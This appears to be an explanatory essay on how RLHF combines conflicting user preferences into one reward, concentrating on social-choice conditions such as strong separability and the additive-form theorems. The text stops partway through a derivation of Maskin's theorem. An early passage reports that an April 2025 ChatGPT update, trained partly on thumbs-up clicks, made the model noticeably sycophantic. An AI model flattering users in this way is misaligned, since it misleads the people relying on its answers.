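# Combining many users' conflicting preferences into one reward, and whether indifferent users can be ignored

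## How many users' judgements become one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system using people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People say which of two answers they prefer, or score each answer, and training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. These people often disagree, but training requires a single number for each answer, so the procedure has to settle their disagreements, whether or not anyone designed it to.

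Combining users' conflicting preferences into one reward requires deciding how to treat users who find two answers equally good. Philosophers and economists were debating whether to leave such people out long before chatbots existed, because letting only the others decide seems natural but has more implications than one would expect.

### From judgements to a reward

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe the standard pipeline in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. A language model already trained on a large body of text generates candidate answers to prompts. Human evaluators see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one, though in some variants they rank several answers or score them. Developers then fit a reward model, typically a neural network, which takes an answer and returns a number, the reward. They choose its parameters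 to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an evaluator picks one answer over another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers receive higher rewards.

The basic version pools all users' judgements and fits the reward model without information about who made each one. The fitting step assumes that all the judgements reflect a single true reward, plus noise.

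Laboratories now use a reward built from many users' judgements as one component of training. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals with different weights. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's written rules of behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like them. An update in April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release.

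In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic names both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model supplies the judgements instead of a person. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic puts more emphasis on training towards the values in a written constitution, but still reports that crowd workers help through "preference selection". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data among the training text. Claude now makes some of the comparisons itself, ranking possible responses in light of the constitution.

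Another recent change is the use of rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging answers to a given prompt. *C2* (2026) reports that researchers have taken up rubrics as reward signals for open-ended tasks. Rubric methods can still rely on comparisons. In the method of *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one component writes the rubric and another uses it to judge answers. Both learn from a dataset of answer pairs, each with one recorded winner, before their judgements are used as rewards.

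Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a finished model's reward comes from people's comparisons. Even if some of it comes from a written document instead, somebody has to decide whose views go into the document and how to combine them, as Conitzer and colleagues point out about constitutions. When OpenAI gathered public views on its Model Spec in 2025, each participant ranked four answers to a prompt, and the company focused on preferences that participants shared. That is a sensible place to begin, but it doesn't settle the cases where people disagree.

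### Error and disagreement

Suppose 100 people each compare the same two answers once, and 60 choose the first. The question might be hard, with each person having a 60% chance of spotting the better answer. Or 60 people might firmly want the first kind of answer and 40 just as firmly want the second. The pooled data are the same in both cases, so the fitted reward is too.

When users disagree because a factual question is hard, pooling their judgements is a good idea. Each judgement is a noisy reading of the same fact, and more readings bring the estimate closer to it. Conitzer and colleagues cite work on "epistemic democracy" (voting to settle questions of fact) which suggests that input from a broader group makes answers more accurate. If the evaluators were checking a drug dosage, it would be reasonable for the reward to override the 40 who got it wrong.

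If the 60 and the 40 want different things, there is no error to average away. Raising the reward of the first answer favours the 60 over the 40. That may be the right decision, but calling the minority "noise" hides the fact that it is a choice between people. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. The usual statistical fitting suits people who are estimating a common truth, but it loses that justification when they differ in their values or priorities. Most real feedback probably mixes both kinds of disagreement, as when one evaluator marks an answer down for an error and another for its tone.

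The procedure used to combine preferences can change which alternative comes first. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three alternatives, and three well-known voting methods each put a different alternative first on the same ballots. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a related result from a training experiment with cyclic preferences, where majorities prefer one colour to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. These preferences give no reason to favour any one colour, but the model trained with RLHF ended up returning the same arbitrary colour every time.

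Examples like these are why researchers use social choice theory, the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) split reward learning into two problems. The first is generalising, or predicting how people would judge answers they have not seen. The second is aggregating, or deciding what to do when people's judgements conflict. They argue that RLHF researchers have worked almost entirely on generalising, which is reasonable only if evaluators do not seriously disagree.

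They also warn against applying results from voting theory to reward models unchanged. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks all of them. A reward model has to score an unlimited number of possible answers, and each evaluator sees only a few. So a user who never compared a particular pair of answers may well have a strong preference between them rather than being indifferent, and the collected comparisons cannot show how that user would have judged the pair.

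Conitzer and colleagues propose making the aggregation explicit. Developers would train a model to predict each person's ratings from that person's characteristics, apply it to a sample representing everyone affected, and combine the predicted ratings by a deliberately chosen rule. The predictions could be wrong, but each person in the sample would have a score for every answer, so a designer would have to specify how the rule treats people whose predicted scores for two answers are equal.

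### Two answers and three users

An option is a response, a behaviour or a whole policy of the AI system that is being compared with another. A user is anyone whose judgement is to count, including a paid evaluator who stands in for others. A rating, or level, is a number for how good an option is for one user, or how good that user thinks it is. An aggregation rule takes all users' ratings or comparisons and returns one ranking or one reward. A user is indifferent if the two options are equally good for them, whatever the level, and concerned if one is better for them.

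How much a response benefits a user can differ from how good she thinks it is. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, separates private preferences from "nosy" ones, which are about what happens to other people. A user who would never ask for bomb-making instructions may gain nothing from a system that refuses to give them, but still care very much that it refuses. She is indifferent if rated by personal benefit, but not if rated by her own opinion. Anyone who plans to leave out indifferent users has to choose beforehand which of these ratings to use.

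One requirement on aggregation rules is close to common ground. The Pareto principle holds that if an option is better for some user and worse for none, it ranks higher. Ge and colleagues use a weaker form, which applies only when every voter prefers the same option. They prove that the usual fitting method can fail even that when the reward has to be a linear function of an answer's features, although earlier work had found that the Bradley–Terry model passes when rewards are unrestricted. For indifferent users the gap between the two forms is important. With one indifferent user in the group, the weaker form no longer applies, whereas the full principle lets the concerned users carry the decision as long as they agree. (Ge and colleagues' model in fact rules indifference out, by assuming that no voter gives two options the same reward.)

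The Pareto principle gives no guidance once the concerned users disagree. Take three users who rate answers x and y from 0 to 10.

| User | Answer x | Answer y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 |

Suppose user A prefers x, user B prefers y, and user C is indifferent. How a rule can combine the numbers representing their preferences depends on how far those numbers can be compared between users.

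At a minimum, users' judgements show how each user ranks the options. If they show only that, "3 points better" has no meaning, and we can say only that A and B point in opposite directions.

If the users also share a unit, one point is the same size for each of them. A's gain of 3 from having x then outweighs B's loss of 2, and x wins by 14 to 13 when the ratings are added. Without a common unit, these totals don't show which option should win. If B is a cautious rater who uses half as many points as A for the same range of feeling, B's loss of 2 points equals 4 of A's. That outweighs A's gain of 3, so y should win.

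If the users' scales also share a common zero, a 5 from A stands for the same level as a 5 from B. Comparing options by their total ratings doesn't require this. If B habitually scores everything 3 points too low, correcting for it raises both totals by 3, and x still leads by one. But a rule that compares options by how the worst-off user fares does need a common zero. Considering only A and B, the lower rating before the correction is 4 under x and 5 under y, so the rule favours y. After the correction, B's ratings are 7 for x and 9 for y, so the lower ratings become 7 and 5, and the rule favours x.

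Real ratings help only partly. Community Notes, a case study in the Stanford chapter, has volunteers rate notes attached to social media posts. Its statistical model includes a separate term for each rater because some raters are generally more positive than others. This term gives everyone a common zero, but only by assumption. If the ratings measured how well a system serves people, the model would treat a badly served user as a harsh rater. OpenAI has asked people to rate criteria for responses from −10 to 10, where the sign shows whether the response should meet or avoid the criterion and the size shows how much the participant cares. Zero has a clear meaning on this scale, but it is unknown whether two people who answer 7 care equally. Dai and Fleisig note that theorists often treat the underlying utilities as hidden, perhaps even from the person who has them.

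Changing the unit or zero point of C's scale leaves C's two equal scores equal, so establishing that C is indifferent requires no comparison between people. But saying that C's score of 2 is low compared with A's 8 requires a common scale, which ratings often lack.

C's score can't change which answer wins when the ratings are summed, because it adds the same amount to both totals. It can change the winner if the designer instead takes the median, the middle of the three ratings. One reason to use the median is that it can limit the effect of misreported ratings. Conitzer and colleagues describe an evaluator who thinks a response deserves a 3, while two others give it a 6. By reporting 0 instead, she lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 she wants, but the median stays at 6. In the table above, the median is 4 for x and 5 for y, so y wins. If C gives both answers a 9 instead, the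 medians become 8 and 6, and x wins, even though C is still indifferent and A and B have not changed their ratings.

If the three users were estimating a shared truth, C's equal scores would be evidence that the answers are close in quality. The average gap in favour of x is a third of a point with C included and half a point without. x ranks higher either way, but the size of the gap may matter to a developer who mixes several reward signals. If a safety signal favoured y by 0.4, the total would favour y with C in the average and x with C left out.

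When the ratings stand for what is good for each person, the case for leaving C out is that only A and B have something at stake. C's level, whether 2 or 9, will be the same whichever answer the system gives, and it seems odd for A and B's dispute to depend on a fact that neither answer can change. Strong separability generalizes this idea by requiring that, for every group of users, the ranking of changes within the group does not depend on the levels of users outside it.

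However, an indifferent user's level can matter to someone who cares how people stand relative to one another. If C stays at 2 whichever answer the system gives, x puts A six points above C, while y puts nobody more than four points above C. Such a person may count the larger gap against x, and so will want to know C's level before ranking the two answers.

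## What the separability condition says

Anyone who needs to know C's rating before ranking x and y rejects strong separability. An aggregation rule ranks options, each represented as a list of ratings with one place per user. In the three-user example, answer x is (8, 4, 2) and answer y is (5, 6, 2). Conditions on rankings also apply to rewards because, as Ge and colleagues point out, sorting options by descending reward gives a ranking.

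Working with lists already assumes that nothing about an option matters except its ratings. Economists call this welfarism, and d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, retells an example that Amartya Sen used against it. A well-off person's rating falls from 10 to 8, and a badly-off person's rises from 4 to 7. The cause could be a redistributive tax, or it could be that a cheerful motorcyclist falls into a ditch and a miserable pedestrian, who had nothing to do with the accident, enjoys the sight. The numbers are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the lists must treat both changes the same way. People who would approve only of the tax will want to keep some kinds of satisfaction out of the ratings. Separability is a further assumption about how to combine the ratings once someone has decided what goes into them.

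### Changes for one user and changes for a group

The terms "weak" and "strong" also apply to one person's choices among things with several attributes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook, uses the example of someone choosing a flat by size, location and rent. Her preferences are weakly separable if her ranking of the options for any one attribute, such as rent, never depends on the other two. She might still prefer 50 square metres in the centre to 40 at the beach when both cost £500, but prefer the beach flat when both cost £400. Weak separability allows this reversal because the flats differ in both size and location, but strong separability rules it out.

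Now put users in the place of attributes. Let S be any group of users, let a and b be two lists of ratings for the users in S, and let c and d be two lists of levels for everybody else. The symbol ≻ means "ranks above". Strong separability requires, for every group S and all such lists, that

(a on S, c elsewhere) ≻ (b on S, c elsewhere) exactly when (a on S, d elsewhere) ≻ (b on S, d elsewhere).

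Weak separability is the same requirement with S limited to a single user.

On each side of "exactly when", the users outside S are indifferent, because each of them gives both options the same rating. Replacing c with d changes those ratings, and the condition requires the ranking of the two options to stay the same. In the three-user example, S contains A and B, the lists a and b are (8, 4) and (5, 6), and c and d could be C's ratings of 2 and 9. If the two options tie when the others are at c, they must also tie when the others are at d.

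Weak separability is hard to reject. The textbook describes someone who cares so much about equal pleasure among four friends that she prefers (2, 2, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 2, 8), and (8, 8, 8, 8) to (8, 8, 8, 2). Whether she wants the last friend at 2 or at 8 depends on how the other three are doing, so her preferences are not even weakly separable. They also break the Pareto principle, because she prefers (2, 2, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 2, 8) even though the second is better for one friend and worse for none.

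In fact the Pareto principle guarantees weak separability. When two options differ in only one user's rating, the principle puts the option she rates higher on top, whatever the levels of the others, so the ranking can't vary with those levels. (This takes the full principle, since the weaker form that Ge and colleagues use never covers a case where just one rating changes.)

Strong separability doesn't follow from the Pareto principle. The principle doesn't rank two options when A and B disagree about them, so a rule can let C's level decide the ranking without violating it.

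### How an indifferent user decides under the median

In the three-user example, the rating C gave both options decided the outcome when the rule ranked options by their median rating. An example with ratings further apart shows why. Suppose A rates x at 1 and y at 4, B rates x at 9 and y at 5, and C again rates both options the same.

| C's rating of both options | Median for x | Median for y | Winner |
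|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | y |
| 10 | 9 | 5 | x |

The middle of the three ratings is always the lower of A's and B's when C is at 0, and the higher when C is at 10. C's level therefore determines whether the rule compares the options by how well they suit the less satisfied or the more satisfied of the other two users. These are very different ways of settling a dispute between A and B, and neither has any connection with C's interests. Option y wins when C is below 4, x wins when C is above 5, and the two tie in between.

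The plain median isn't weakly separable either. If B and C are at 5 and 9, raising A from 1 to 4 leaves the median at 5, so A's gain makes no difference. If they are at 0 and 9, the same gain raises the median from 1 to 4. A designer can fix this by breaking ties in favour of the higher total. The new rule satisfies the Pareto principle, since a gain for one user never lowers the median and always raises the total, and so it is weakly separable. It still violates strong separability, because the medians in the table don't tie and both winners therefore stay the same.

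### Why pairs are usually enough

Strong separability covers every possible group, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state the condition only for options that differ in their effects on two people. If ratings can vary smoothly, this restriction doesn't weaken the condition.

Now suppose A, B and C are all concerned, and a fourth user, D, is indifferent. A, B and C rate x at (8, 3, 6) and y at (5, 7, 4). We can construct an intermediate option z by lowering A's rating of x from 8 to 5, the rating A gives y, and raising B's until z is as good as x. (If the rule adds ratings, z is (5, 6, 6).) Only A and B distinguish x from z, so by the condition for pairs, x and z tie at any level of D. A rates z and y equally, so only B and C distinguish them, and the condition for pairs applies again. D's level therefore can't affect how z compares with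 y, and since x always ties with z, it can't affect how x compares with y. For larger groups, repeating this step removes one concerned user at a time. d'Aspremont uses intermediate options in this way to prove that a rule which adds weighted ratings in every two-person conflict must also do so in conflicts among more people.

The argument works only if z exists, and on a coarse rating scale it may not. Suppose four users can answer only "bad", "fair" or "good". A rule scores these answers 0, 2 and 3 and ranks options by their total score. If two options tie, the rule favours the one with fewer bads when the total is below 7, and the one with more goods when it is 7 or above. If only two users answer differently for the two options, the totals tie only when those users have swapped answers, and the options then remain tied after the tie-break. Every pair of users therefore passes the separability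 condition.

But suppose three of the users answer fair, fair, fair to the first option and bad, good, good to the second, so that each option gets 6 points from them. If the fourth user answers bad to both, the first option wins because it has fewer bads. If the fourth user answers good to both, the second wins because it has more goods. Nobody would choose this rule, but it shows that with coarse feedback, a designer who wants strong separability should require it for every group of users, not just for pairs.

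### Reasons for accepting it

According to d'Aspremont, the economist Marcus Fleming proposed the condition in 1952. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk summarise his argument in *A Cardinal Concept of Welfare* (1952) as being that the condition lets us disregard our ignorance about parts of the world we cannot affect. His examples were present-day Martians and people in the far future. Likewise, a designer choosing between two ways of answering questions about German tax law would not have to find out how well the system serves people who never ask about that subject. With the median rule, however, she can't rank x and y until she knows roughly where C stands.

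This is a good practical reason, but it can't settle the question by itself. If fairness between users matters, the designer needs to know how well the system serves everyone else, even if she would prefer to ignore it.

The economist John Harsanyi used the condition in a 1955 defence of utilitarianism. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, he justified it as an extension of the individualism behind the Pareto principle. If only two people are affected and they agree, the Pareto principle makes the verdict depend only on their evaluations. Separability extends this to cases where they disagree. Both conditions are meant to exclude any interests of a state or culture beyond those of its members.

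The step from agreement to disagreement assumes more than it appears to. Someone who asks about C because she cares how users stand relative to one another is comparing individuals, not defending the interests of a state or a culture.

Fleming and Harsanyi gave a partial answer, both stressing that a person can be affected even if her income stays the same, because her well-being may depend on how her income compares with other people's. If C minds A's advantage, her ratings of x and y should differ, so she is not an indifferent user. The condition applies only to users who are still indifferent once their ratings include such effects.

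In 1957, Fleming suggested another argument, which uses prospects (options with uncertain results). According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, it derives separability from two principles. One is the Pareto principle applied to prospects, which implies that two prospects are equally good if they are equally good for everyone. The other is a dominance principle, on which a prospect is better if its result is better however things turn out. The median example shows how such an argument can work. Suppose a fair coin determines C's level, and two policies respond to it differently.

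| | Heads (C at 0) | Tails (C at 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | y | x |
| Policy 2 | x | y |

The median rule ranks policy 1 higher on heads, because y beats x when C is at 0, and on tails, because x beats y when C is at 10. By dominance, policy 1 is better. But each user faces the same chances under both policies. A gets 4 or 1, B gets 5 or 9, and C gets 0 or 10, each with probability one half. The policies are therefore equally good for everyone, so by the Pareto principle for prospects neither is better. Any rule that reverses its ranking when an indifferent user's level changes leads to the same contradiction.

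Defenders of such a rule must give up one of the two principles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some philosophers keep the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain but reject it for prospects. An egalitarian has a motive for doing so, because the policies give each person the same chances but differ in who ends up well off alongside whom. If the coin lands heads, the three users end up at 4, 5 and 0 under policy 1, and at 1, 9 and 0 under policy 2.

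Sometimes the condition needs no ethical argument. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) observe that every assumption ruling out comparisons of levels between people implies it. If moving the zero point of any one user's scale must not change the ranking, then moving C from 0 to 10 must not change it either. A designer who trusts only the gaps between each user's ratings must therefore accept strong separability. She can choose whether to accept it only if she also thinks that C's 2 is really lower than A's 8.

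### Its names, and two conditions that resemble it

The condition has several names. Sen called people who are indifferent between all the options "unconcerned", so d'Aspremont and Gevers called the condition "separability with respect to unconcerned individuals". By 1985 d'Aspremont had shortened this to "separability". Other economists call it the "elimination of indifferent individuals". In reward learning, *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) calls it "Independence of Unconcerned Agents" and includes it among six axioms for combining users' rewards, all taken from the economic literature.

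Sen's definition covers only users who are indifferent between all possible answers, and hardly any chatbot user is. D'Aspremont's later version covers anyone who is indifferent between the two options being compared. The two versions are equivalent if the ranking of two options depends only on users' ratings of those two, as economists in this tradition usually assume. Under that assumption, Sen's version applies more widely than it may seem to.

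Strong separability compares lists of the same length, in which the indifferent users keep their places and only their levels change. "Elimination" is therefore a misleading word for it, since no one is removed. Removing a user and merging two groups of voters are separate matters.

| Condition | What changes | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Strong separability | The level at which some users are indifferent between two options | The ranking of the two options |
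| Deletion | An indifferent user leaves the group | The ranking of the two options |
| Ranking separability | Two separate groups of voters that produce the same ranking merge | That ranking |

Deletion is the stricter of the two conditions on indifferent users. If removing C never changes the ranking, then the rankings with C at 0 and with C at 10 must both match the ranking without C, so C's level can't matter. But a rule can ignore C's level and still change its ranking when C is removed. For example, a rule could add ratings when there are three users but add their square roots when there are two. This rule is strongly separable for each number of users. With all three users present, the ratings from A and B total 10 for x and 9 for y, and C adds the same amount to both, so x wins. Without C, the square roots total 4 for x and about 4.24 for y, so y wins.

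Ranking separability applies when groups produce the same ranking, even if their levels differ. If A and B together rank x above y while C alone produces a tie, the two groups' rankings differ, so the condition does not restrict the result of merging them.

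## Why separability leads to adding up

Rules that add ratings are strongly separable, and so are rules that transform each rating before adding, for instance by taking its square root. Economists have proved that, under a few further assumptions, no other rules are strongly separable. Under those assumptions, a designer who wants the rating levels of indifferent users never to matter has to use a rule that adds ratings or transformed ratings.

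### The theorem

A ranking has an additive form if each user has a transform V, a function that turns her rating into a number, such that options rank in order of

V_A(A's rating) + V_B(B's rating) + V_C(C's rating) + …

The transforms can differ between users. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Fleming was the first to prove that separability leads to this form, in the same 1952 paper that proposed the condition. Debreu (1959) proved a more general version in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*.

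Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, gives a precise statement. Suppose that ratings vary continuously, that every combination of users' ratings is possible, and that at least three users matter, in the sense that changing such a user's rating alone can make an option better or worse. Then a ranking has an additive form with continuous transforms exactly when it is

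- complete (of any two options, one ranks at least as high as the other),
- transitive (if x ranks at least as high as y, and y as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z),
- continuous (if x ranks above y, so does every option whose ratings are close enough to those of x), and
- strongly separable.

Wakker's version of separability covers a change in one indifferent user's level. It extends to changes in several indifferent users' levels, because we can make those changes one user at a time.

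The transforms are almost unique. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that additive scores for the same ranking can differ only in their unit and zero point. Multiplying all the transforms by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. Adding a constant to any of them doesn't either, since the constant appears in both totals. But doubling only A's transform would change how her gains trade off against B's. The ranking therefore determines how much each gain counts relative to every other, including gains to other people.

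An additive form can be hard to recognise. For example, multiplying positive ratings ranks options in the same order as adding their logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The theorem concerns only this order. A developer could use either the product or the sum of logarithms as the reward and get the same best answer, but the gaps in reward between answers would differ.

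### Measuring everyone's gains with one rod

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs almost no mathematics. They describe three people who each like one kind of fruit, but the argument also works for users A, B and C with ratings that start at 0 and have no upper limit. The proof also assumes that a higher rating for one user always makes an option better.

We can use a small gain for A, say from 0 to 1, to mark out a scale for B. B's first mark is the rating that makes B's rise from 0 exactly as good as A's gain. The second mark is the rating that makes B's rise from the first mark as good as that same gain, and so on up the scale. Each comparison is between two options in which C has the same rating. Strong separability lets us leave C's rating unspecified, since without it B's marks might move when C's rating changed.

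We can mark C's scale against the rod in the same way, leaving B's rating unspecified. A's own scale needs a different rod, because the current one is A's step from 0 to 1, and A can't take that step while also rising from 1 to something higher. We can use B's first step instead, since it is worth the same as A's.

Suppose the marks turn out as follows.

| Steps | A's rating | B's rating | C's rating |
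|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

We next show that taking a step from B and giving one to C leaves an option exactly as good as before. Take the option (0, 4, 3), where B has two steps and C has one. Replacing B's second step with the rod gives (1, 1, 3), which is equally good because of how we chose B's marks. Replacing the rod with a second step for C gives (0, 1, 6), which is equally good because of how we chose C's marks. So (0, 4, 3) ties with (0, 1, 6).

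This argument uses separability three times. First, B's marks have to be valid when C is at 3, although we made them without fixing C's rating. Second, C's marks have to be valid when B is at 1. Third, A's rating changes only in the intermediate steps and returns to 0, so she is indifferent between the first option and the last. By separability, those two options would still tie if she were at any other level in both.

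We can use the same reasoning to move steps from C to A through B. For example, (1, 0, 3) ties with (1, 1, 0), which ties with (4, 0, 0). By repeating such moves, we can convert any option into one where A has all the steps and the others are at 0. Two such options are easy to compare because the one with more steps for A is better.

The ratings (4, 1, 3) have 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 steps and (0, 9, 0) have 3, so the first set is better, even though it adds up to 8 and the second adds up to 9. Counting steps means adding transformed ratings. In this example, the transform is the square root for A and B, and a third of the rating for C.

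Most ratings fall between marks. A smaller rod puts the marks closer together, and as it shrinks, the ratio of the number of steps in one gain to the number in another converges. These limits determine the transforms. On a scale that stops at 10, A's rating might reach the top before A has received everyone's steps, so the proof needs more care, but Wakker's statement covers such scales too.

### What goes wrong without the assumptions

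The proof depends on long chains of ties, so it needs the ranking to be transitive. Majority rule ignores indifferent users, since they vote for neither option, but it can produce cycles. For example, if three users rate option A (3, 1, 2), option B (2, 3, 1) and option C (1, 2, 3), a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No scores can reproduce this cycle, whether or not they are sums.

Completeness is needed for a similar reason. A cautious designer might rank one option above another only when the Pareto principle requires it, and otherwise refuse to compare them. This policy never depends on an indifferent user's level, but no score can represent it, because any two scores can be compared.

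Continuity guarantees that the marks exist. Leximin, the rule that favours the worst-off user and breaks ties by the next worst-off, is strongly separable but not continuous. Suppose C is rated well above A and B, and the rod is A's rise from 0 to 1. B's first mark under leximin is then 1. His second mark would be a rating b that makes (0, b) as good as (1, 1), but no b is high enough, because A would still be at 0.

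Of the assumptions, the one that ratings vary continuously is the furthest from real feedback, which often comes as stars or thumbs. Suppose five users, A to E, can answer only thumbs up or thumbs down. A rule gives an option 4 points for a thumbs-up from A, 8 from B, 5 from C, 9 from D and 10 from E. The option with more points wins, but the rule breaks some ties as follows, whatever the remaining users answer.

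| Thumbs up from | Ranks above thumbs up from |
|---|---|
| D | A and C |
| B and C | A and D |
| A and E | C and D |
| A, C and D | B and E |

These are the only ties that arise between options with different answers, so the ranking is complete and transitive. It is also strongly separable, because users who answer the same for both options never affect the result. But no set of points can reproduce it. Across the four rows, A, C and D each appear twice on the left and twice on the right, while B and E appear once on each side. The total points on the left and right must therefore be equal, but every row requires the left to have more. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg published the pattern behind this example in 1959, in work on probability.

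Mathematicians know exactly which rankings on such coarse scales have an additive form, but according to Wakker, the conditions form an infinite sequence, so there is no straightforward way to test them. A few users with finer scales would help. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* reports that the classical theorems still hold when only some scales are rich enough to produce the ties that the proof needs. Three such scales are enough if separability is the only condition available.

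The proof also uses options that may never occur, such as one in which A does very well and everyone else is at 0. *From local to global additive representation* (Chateauneuf and Wakker, 1993) extends Debreu's theorem to some sets of options that leave out certain combinations. When a user's rating already reflects how other people are treated, whether levels can be combined freely becomes a serious question.

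### Why two users are not enough

With only two users, strong separability is the same as weak separability, so it requires nothing beyond the Pareto principle. Many rules satisfy that principle without being additive.

One example is to score an option by twice the lower rating plus the higher. Raising either rating always raises the score, so the rule satisfies the Pareto principle and is strongly separable for two users. It gives these scores:

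| Option (A, B) | Score | Option (A, B) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 4 | (2, 1) | 4 |
| (2, 6) | 10 | (3, 4) | 10 |
| (0, 6) | 6 | (3, 1) | 5 |

Suppose transforms V_A and V_B represented this ranking. The ties in the top two rows would give V_A(0) + V_B(4) = V_A(2) + V_B(1) and V_A(2) + V_B(6) = V_A(3) + V_B(4). Adding these equations and cancelling V_A(2) and V_B(4) leaves V_A(0) + V_B(6) = V_A(3) + V_B(1). So (0, 6) and (3, 1) would also have to tie, but the rule scores them 6 and 5.

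For two users, then, the theorem also needs what Wakker calls the Thomsen condition, which requires the third tie to follow from the other two.

With a third user C who matters, strong separability makes the extra condition unnecessary. The tie between (0, 4) and (2, 1) shows that A's rise from 0 to 2 is worth as much as B's rise from 1 to 4. We can choose a gain for C that is worth as much as A's rise, and it must also be worth as much as B's rise. By separability, C's gain matches A's rise at any level of B, and matches B's rise at any level of A.

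The options (2, 6) and (3, 4) tie when C is at the same level in both. Giving C the gain compensates for lowering A from 2 to 0 in the first option, and also for lowering B from 4 to 1 in the second. The resulting options still tie, and C is still at the same level in both, so (0, 6) must tie with (3, 1). A three-user rule that treats A and B this way whenever C's rating is fixed therefore can't be strongly separable.

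If a system has only two users, a designer needs some other reason to add. She could require her rule for two people to fit her rules for larger groups. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson formulate such a requirement in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (1999). For any group, they take the single rating that, if every member had it, would be exactly as good as the group's actual ratings. Replacing each member's rating with this one must leave any larger population that includes the group equally well off overall. Together with continuity, the Pareto principle and equal treatment of users, this requirement gives an additive form for every number of people, including two. It is stronger than separability for one fixed group because it connects rules for groups of different sizes.

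### Choosing the weights and the shape of the transform

The theorem doesn't determine which transforms a designer should use. For example, a rule that counts A's rating a hundred times as heavily as anyone else's is strongly separable. The theorem doesn't even require a transform to rise with its user's rating, although the Pareto principle does.

To rule out such favouritism, she can require that swapping two users' ratings leaves an option equally good. If A at 7 and B at 3 is as good as A at 3 and B at 7, then V_A(7) + V_B(3) = V_A(3) + V_B(7), so both users' transforms rise by the same amount between 3 and 7. This holds for any two ratings, so V_A and V_B can differ only by a constant. The constant doesn't affect comparisons, so she can use the same transform for every user. Blackorby and colleagues call the resulting rules "generalized utilitarian".

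This kind of impartiality requires a 7 from A to mean the same as a 7 from B. A designer who doubts that users' ratings can be compared may prefer not to assume this, but any additive reward still trades A's gains against B's at some rate. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that Harsanyi saw a parallel with decisions under uncertainty. Someone who chooses consistently acts as if she had assigned probabilities, even when she lacks the evidence to do so objectively. Similarly, a consistent moral agent acts as if she had compared people's gains. A pooled reward model makes this comparison implicitly.

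When everybody has the same transform, the main remaining question is its shape. If it is a straight line, each extra point of benefit counts equally, and the result is utilitarianism. If it rises more and more slowly, a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is, and the result is prioritarianism. Strong separability and the Pareto principle also allow a transform that curves upwards, which favours people who are already well off.

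Answers x and y from the original example show the difference. A, B and C rate x at (8, 4, 2) and y at (5, 6, 2).

| Transform | Total for x | Total for y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rating itself | 14 | 13 | x |
| Its square root | 6.24 | 6.10 | x |
| Minus one divided by it | −0.875 | −0.867 | y |

With a slight bend, A's larger gain still counts for more. With a sharper bend, B's smaller gain outweighs it because B starts from a lower level. C's level makes no difference in any of the three rows. A prioritarian ranking can therefore be strongly separable and still give priority to the badly off, because the weight of B's gain depends on B's own level, not on how far he is behind A or ahead of C.

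The measuring rod shows only which gains count equally in the ranking, not how much the transform should bend. If B's marks are at 1, 4 and 9, the ranking might give priority to the worse off. Or it might be utilitarian, with B reporting benefits on a stretched scale where the rise from 4 to 9 helps him no more than the rise from 0 to 1. To tell these apart, the designer needs an independent measure of how much B benefits.

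### Maskin's condition for a straight transform

*A Theorem on Utilitarianism* (Maskin, 1978) assumes continuity, the Pareto principle, impartiality and strong separability. It adds the condition that the ranking must not change when every user's ratings are multiplied by the same positive number and the same constant is added to all of them. Together, these conditions force the transform to be a straight line.

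Both parts of the condition are needed. The square root passes the test for multiplication, since multiplying every rating by 4 doubles every total, but it fails the test for addition. Two users at 1 tie with one at 4 and one at 0, because both totals are 2. If everyone gains 5 points, the totals become about 4.90 for the equal option and 5.24 for the unequal one, so the tie disappears. Some exponential transforms pass the test for addition but fail the one for multiplication.

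Maskin's proof starts by setting the transform g so that g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. Let m be the rating with g(m) = 1/2, so that two users at m tie with one at 1 and one at 0. The condition allows us to stretch and shift this tie. It follows that for any two ratings, the point a fraction m of the way from the lower to the higher has a value exactly halfway between theirs. Repeated use of this fact determines m:

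- Between m and 1, the point is 2m − m², and its value is 3/4.
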